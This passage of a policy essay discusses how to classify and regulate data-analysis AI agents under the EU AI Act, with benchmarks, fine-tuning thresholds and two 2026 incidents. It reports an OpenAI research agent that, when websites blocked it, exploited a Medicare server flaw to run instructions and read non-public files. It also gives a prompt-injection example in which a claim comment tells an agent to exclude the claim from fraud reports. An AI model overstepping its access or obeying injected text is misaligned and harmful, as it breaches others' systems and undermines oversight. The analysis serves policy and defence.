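If the agent's checks catch half of the mistakes, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

### The abilities that remain

The model keeps all its other abilities when it is given a narrow job. Most are harmless, but two matter for safety, and the agent needs both for data analysis.

An agent that can run any program it writes can use the same tool to convert dates or to search a network for weak passwords. An agency that uses it to analyze records can't take the tool away without ending the analysis, but it can confine the programs to a sandbox, a closed environment that holds a copy of the records and has no network connection.

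The agent also follows instructions in ordinary language. It reads both the official's request and the claim records as text, so it may treat something written in a record as an instruction. A claimant could write in the comments box that staff have already checked this claim and that the agent should leave it out of the fraud report. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It doesn't work on the fraud-scoring model, which takes in only a fixed set of numbers, but it could work even on an agent used only to correct misspelt addresses.

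### Tests of data-analysis agents

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) is a test based on the work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. It has about 450 tasks, which use a file of card transactions, a long list of fee rules and a manual that explains them. An easy task might be to name the card scheme with the highest rate of fraud. For a hard one, the agent might have to learn from the manual how fees work, find the rules that apply to one merchant and calculate what that merchant owes. Every answer is a number, a word or a short list, so a computer can mark it. The best agent in the original paper solved about three quarters of the easy tasks but only 14.55% of the hard ones.

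Later in 2025, Google researchers raised the score on the hard tasks to about 45% with an agent described in *DS-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). The agent first writes a description of every file. It then plans one step at a time, and after each step the model checks whether the plan is good enough to answer the question. Hard tasks took 5.6 rounds on average and easy ones 3. Without the file descriptions, the score on the hard tasks fell to about 27%, so much of the agent's success came from describing the data before analysing it.

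*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) has 104 tasks that draw on about 1,700 files from fields such as archaeology and astronomy. The best system got 55% right when it had to find the relevant files itself. With the right files supplied, the best score was only 62%, so most failures came from the analysis rather than the search.

These scores are from 2025, and agents built on the models of December 2026 should do much better. But higher scores would not be enough to show that the welfare agency can rely on its agent, because every task in these tests has a known answer. Nobody knows how many undetected frauds the claim records contain, so an automatic marker could not tell if the agent's estimate was badly wrong.

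### The DNA search and the Medicare breach

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

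The agents did almost 20,000 agent-hours of data analysis. An exemption for data-analysis tools would cover the whole project, as well as a similar search for something dangerous.

The Medicare breach began with an even more ordinary task, internet research into public spending on medicine. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team was using an internal model for this research on 18 June. When websites repeatedly blocked the agent, it looked for other ways to get the information. One of these took it into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the government agency Services Australia, where it read non-public files and wrote to the server.

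Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds detail from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI said the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions "without a private account or password". The model used this access to read parts of the site's program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information.

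*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as containing private information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described its contents as non-sensitive statistics, which fits OpenAI's email better, so the direct damage seems to have been small. The case is important because nobody had asked the agent to attack anything. It was trying to answer a question about spending and treated a refusal as a technical problem.

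Australia also learned of the breach late. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It used an address meant for public tip-offs, and agency staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

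OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and described the breaches as unauthorised access during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig report that its main technical change was to block agents in these research environments from the live internet and have them read stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI also increased its monitoring, which it believes would now alert staff to such behaviour.

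The Australian government ordered a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 recommendations. The third, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes, is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Express Tribune's headline, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), is therefore firmer than the text supports, at least on reporting. Mandatory reporting would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The duty would depend on what an agent had done, so officials would not first have to decide whether it was a narrow tool or a general one.

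The review also set out options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking laws usually require a person who meant to gain unauthorised access, and OpenAI says nobody did. A failure-to-prevent offence would instead punish a company for not taking proper steps to stop the wrong, as Australia's foreign bribery law already does. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), treats the breach as an early example of wider risks from advanced AI. The government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and is expected to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

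### Who is responsible for the data agent in the EU

Responsibility for the welfare agency's data agent is split between the model's developer, the software company that connected the model to the files, and the agency.

If the model is the one with 400 billion parameters whose training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its developer must already meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. These duties are the same whether the agency uses the agent for street names or for fraud.

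The software company provides an AI system, and the company's duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, judged by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the company sells the system to welfare offices for finding fraud, the system is high-risk, so the company has the provider's duties and the welfare offices have the deployer's.

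But a software company is more likely to sell a general assistant for office data, and then Article 25 can change the agency's role. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, expressly including a general-purpose AI system, so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. So does anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or who puts their own name on one without a contract that divides the duties differently.

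| Situation | Provider of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| The software company sells the agent for finding benefit fraud | The software company |
| It sells a general assistant, and the agency uses it to flag suspicious claims | The agency, under Article 25 |
| The agency's own programmers connect the model to the claim files to flag suspicious claims | The agency, from the start |
| The agent only corrects misspelt street names | Probably nobody, because the use is not high-risk |
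| The agent trains a separate fraud-scoring model, which the agency then uses | The agency, for the scoring model |

When Article 25 makes the agency the provider, the software company stops being the provider of that system. The company must still cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Most sellers of general assistants have a reason to prohibit this in their terms. The agency would then have to document and test a system it did not design, without a right under Article 25 to the designer's documents.

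The agency could ask the model's developer for information, which the developer owes to those who build AI systems on its model. But it is unclear whether an agency that has only typed a new instruction counts as having built a system. Dividing responsibility for general-purpose AI is difficult in practice partly because the law can make one party responsible even when that party lacks the knowledge to meet its obligations.

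A new kind of request can change the roles, even if the software and the model stay the same. For example, an official might ask the agent to correct street names on Monday, and a colleague might ask it on Tuesday which claims look dishonest. Article 25 sets no minimum number of uses, though an agency that broke its own rules once could fairly argue that the system's purpose had not changed. That argument would fail if caseworkers asked about dishonest claims every week. The agency should therefore decide in advance which requests staff may make, and have the software company block the others where it can.

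This will affect the agency in practice only from 2 December 2027, when the duties for high-risk uses begin to apply. The agency has until then to find a supplier that will accept the provider's role or share its documentation.

### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

If the agency fine-tuned the model on its own records, it could in principle become the provider of a general-purpose model, with separate duties from those of a high-risk system's provider. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models treat a company that modifies a model as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

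Suppose each of the two million claims contains 500 tokens, which makes a billion tokens, and the agency trains all the model's weights on them three times:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁹) = 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

A third of the original compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 1,700 times the compute of the agency's fine-tuning. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so only the amount of text matters. The developer used 15 trillion tokens, so the agency would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion. No welfare agency has that much text about its claims. The test therefore exempts almost every customer, as intended. It would mainly apply to AI companies that continue training another developer's model on a large scale.

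A threshold set as a fixed share of compute is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure how much a change affects the model's behaviour. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, removed many of its safeguards. Harmless training data could also weaken the safeguards, though by less. The agency could therefore make its agent less safe by accident, using a tiny fraction of the compute that would make the agency a model provider.

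Wang and colleagues point out that a customer can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer doesn't need to know what the fine-tuning is for. So when the agency fine-tunes the model, the developer's safety tests were run on a version the agency no longer uses, and the agency has no duty as a model provider to repeat them. The duties on high-risk systems partly fill this gap if the agent flags suspicious claims, because they require the whole system to be accurate and secure, but they don't fill it if the agent only corrects street names.

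### Classifying by purpose

A rule based on intended purpose handles harm to claimants well, because it treats a regression model and an agent alike if both flag claims for fraud. It also requires almost no paperwork for an agent that corrects street names.

A review based on the project's purpose would have missed the Medicare breach. The project was research into public spending on medicine, and an official reading a description of it beforehand would have had no reason to worry. Purpose is a good guide to what can go wrong with a narrow tool, because the tool can do nothing else, but an agent may do things outside its intended purpose.

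A software company can also easily declare a purpose that doesn't match how its product will be used. It can advertise a general assistant, forbid high-risk uses in its terms and expect many customers to ignore the ban. Article 25 is a reasonable response because it assigns responsibility according to actual use, but it shifts the burden to the party that knows least about the system.

### Classifying by the underlying model

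A rule based on the model puts duties on the developer, the only party that can test whether a model tends to work around refusals. That tendency caused the Medicare breach. No customer could have trained the tendency away, and having thousands of customers test for it separately would be wasteful.

However, such a rule applies the same duties to every installation of a model. The same model might correct addresses in a sandbox at one agency and control live payments at another. Duties designed for live payments would burden the sandbox for no benefit, while duties designed for the sandbox would leave the payments unprotected. A compute threshold also leaves out agents that run on small distilled models, even though a modest model can do a great deal of damage if it has permission to change two million payments.

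The EU's definition also excludes research models that are not yet on the market, and OpenAI's agent ran on an internal model. California's rules cover internal use, but their requirement to report critical incidents probably would not have applied to a breach that hurt nobody.

### Classifying by access and permissions

The remaining option is to classify an agent by what it can read, what it can change, and how much it can do without human approval. Companies already assess agents this way for their own use. For example, the governance framework *Separating Capability from Permission* assesses autonomy. The AI Act relies much less on access. It requires high-risk systems to be secure and open to human oversight, but broad permissions alone do not make a system high-risk.

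Limits on access are useful because some of them hold however badly the model behaves. Suppose the data agent wrongly stops one payment in every thousand. With unrestricted access to two million live claims, it could cut off 2,000 families overnight. If the payments system accepts only 50 changes before an official has to approve more, the agent can cut off at most 50 families without approval, even if every one of its decisions is wrong. Testing the model can make such errors less likely, but it can't cap the number of families affected. OpenAI's own remedy was also a limit on access, since an agent that sees only stored copies of web pages can't break into the servers they came from.

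However, an agent's access is not always a good guide to the harm it can cause. An agent with a read-only copy of the claims and no network connection has about as little access as a useful agent can have, but it can still produce a biased list of suspects. If officials then demand documents from everyone on the list, the families suffer as they did in the Netherlands, where the risk model never had the power to stop a payment.

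Ranking the agency's tools by access also puts the deduplication script above an agent confined to a sandbox, because the script can delete live claims. That ranking is correct for harms such as a twin losing a benefit, but it is useless for assessing loss of control, because the script will never act to gain more access than it has.

The hardest problem is that an agent may be able to reach systems it has no permission to use. OpenAI's agent had permission to use the internet, but not to run instructions on a Medicare server. It gained that ability by finding a flaw in a website that somebody else had built. Anyone who reviewed its permissions on 17 June would have seen only web access, which many ordinary chatbots have. A weaker model with the same permissions would have stopped at the first few blocks. To know what an agent can reach, an assessor therefore has to know how good the underlying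 model is at finding ways in.

So access cannot replace the other two tests, but it is the most useful addition to them. Legislators could require extra precautions when an agent runs on a capable general-purpose model and can act on live systems, whatever its declared purpose. These might include a limit on the changes the agent can make without approval, a log it can't edit, and prompt notice to anyone whose systems it enters without authorisation. The software company would be the natural choice to build the first two, because it connects the model to everything else.

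The welfare agency could avoid these extra duties by giving its agent a copy of the records and no network connection, which is enough for cleaning data and writing a report. The agency would still have the duties that come with flagging claims for fraud. The equivalent choice for OpenAI's researchers was to work from stored web pages. These go out of date and leave things out, which hinders research that depends on current information, but it would have mattered little for a study of public spending on medicine.
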